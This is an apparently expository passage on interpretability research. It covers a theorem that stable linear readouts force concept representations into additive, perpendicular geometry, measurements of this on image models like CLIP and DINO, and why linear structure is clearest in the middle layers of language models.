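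Train the colour readout without the blue square. It has to separate BD from the segment between RD and RS, so let p be the point of that segment nearest to BD. Now train it without the blue disc, and let q be the point of the same segment nearest to BS. Stability requires the same readout in both cases, so the two shortest lines must be the same vector:

BD − p = BS − q, and therefore BS − BD = q − p.

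Both p and q lie on the red segment. The step from blue disc to blue square is thus parallel to the step from red disc to red square, and no longer. Leaving out a red combination instead gives the same result with the colours exchanged, so the two steps have equal length. They also have to point the same way, or no linear readout could decode shape. It follows that

BS − BD = RS − RD.

Changing the shape adds the same vector whatever the colour, which is the additive part of the theorem. The four points therefore form a parallelogram, with p = RD and q = RS.

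The red point nearest to BD is the end RD, so the parallelogram's angle at RD is at least 90 degrees. The angle at RS is at least 90 degrees for the same reason. Neighbouring angles of a parallelogram add to 180 degrees, so both are right angles and the parallelogram is a rectangle.

Even when colour is linearly decodable, a trained linear readout can get it wrong for a combination missing from training. For example, the representations might form a skewed parallelogram, with the red disc at (0, 0), the blue disc at (2, 0), the red square at (2, 1) and the blue square at (4, 1). Colour is linearly decodable here because x − 2y is 0 for red and 2 for blue. But if the training data leaves out the blue disc, the widest-margin boundary runs halfway between the two squares, at x = 3. The blue disc is at x = 2, so the readout classifies it as red.

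With less skew, this error disappears. If the points are (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 4) and (5, 4), in the same order, every readout trained on three combinations classifies the fourth correctly, for both concepts. The boundaries still depend on which combination was missing. The colour boundary is at x = 3 without the blue disc and at x = 2 without the red square. All these readouts are correct by some margin, so moving one point slightly would not cause an error, even though the features would no longer add up exactly.

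So a network can answer correctly on new combinations without exact addition or right angles. Both follow from the stability condition, which is demanding. With endless training on separable data, all the probabilities approach 0 or 1, and any two accurate readouts end up agreeing. The condition is therefore restrictive only if it compares the widest-margin readouts before their weights grow without limit. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions.

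### What the theorem assumes about the readout

Transferability already requires that a linear readout can decode every concept on all combinations. The theorem therefore assumes linear decodability and does not explain why it arises. Given that assumption, it shows when the concepts' contributions to the representation must also add up and be perpendicular.

The result does not cover properties that depend on other properties, because the concepts must vary freely. For example, two binary properties a and b, together with whether they agree, would need eight combinations, but only four can occur. The theorem also gives a minimum width of one dimension per concept, however many values each concept has. This fits the earlier example of 113 answers on a line.

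For a network with a multilayer head, Uselis and colleagues count everything before the final matrix as part of the encoder, so their conclusion applies to the activations just before that matrix and not to the hidden state that enters the head. They exclude more powerful readouts because one with enough capacity could make almost any encoder look compositional by memorising. That reason doesn't apply to a limited multilayer head that generalises well, but the theorem doesn't cover that case either. They also treat the encoder as fixed, whereas in practice a network learns its encoder from one collection of data.

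### Measurements on image models

Uselis and colleagues compared the theorem's predictions with three families of pretrained image models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. The test images varied in properties such as shape, size, colour and position. They estimated the vector for each value of a concept by averaging the hidden states of all images with that value. They then measured how much of the variation in the hidden states a sum of these vectors explains, within the directions that linear probes use.

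| Measure | Trained models | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by addition | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Average cosine within a concept | 0.53 to 0.55 | Not compared here |
| Average cosine between concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

The sum of separate contributions explains about half of the variation, so these models are well short of the ideal. The low cosines between concepts would mean little by themselves, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. They are more informative because the value for an untrained encoder is higher.

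The researchers also trained linear probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. Models whose features were closer to additive were more accurate on the new combinations. This is a correlation across models, and a generally better model could score higher on both additivity and accuracy. The result is consistent with the theorem, but also with the milder geometry in which readouts generalise correctly without a perfect rectangle.

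### Clearest in the middle

Training text may also determine which relations become linear. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-J and OLMo 7B, looking for a linear map from the hidden state of a subject, such as a country, to that of the related object, such as its capital. The map worked for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training text but failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. It is still unclear whether frequency causes the difference, since these relations also differ in other ways.

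Lee and colleagues list many studies in which linear structure is clearest in the middle layers. Neither frequency nor the theory about output heads explains this. Most of the theory, including the account of Jiang and colleagues, concerns the last hidden state. Probing and steering for sentiment peak in the middle layers and then decline. Information about time and place levels off around halfway through the network. In one model with 28 layers, probes and interventions for properties such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy worked best at the fifteenth. Several of the known nonlinear structures, by contrast, are clearest in the last layer.

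The choice of features may explain part of the puzzle. Sentiment and truthfulness are properties of a text, while the last hidden state has to help predict the next token. The last layer would have the advantage in a probe for that token, because the model's own head decodes it linearly from that layer. A layer further from the loss can also keep information that the output does not need, as the layer before a projection head does.

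The linear maps inside the network may also favour linear representations. Each attention and MLP block takes its input through a linear map, and a feature that appears in the middle layers is available to every block that follows. Early layers have not yet computed most abstract features, and only the output head takes its input from the last hidden state, so the effect should be largest in the middle layers. Nobody has yet isolated this effect. One test would be to insert a small nonlinear network before the later blocks' input matrices, keep the output head linear, and retrain the model. If the later blocks' linear inputs are responsible, linear probes should do worse in the middle layers of that model than in those of an ordinary one.
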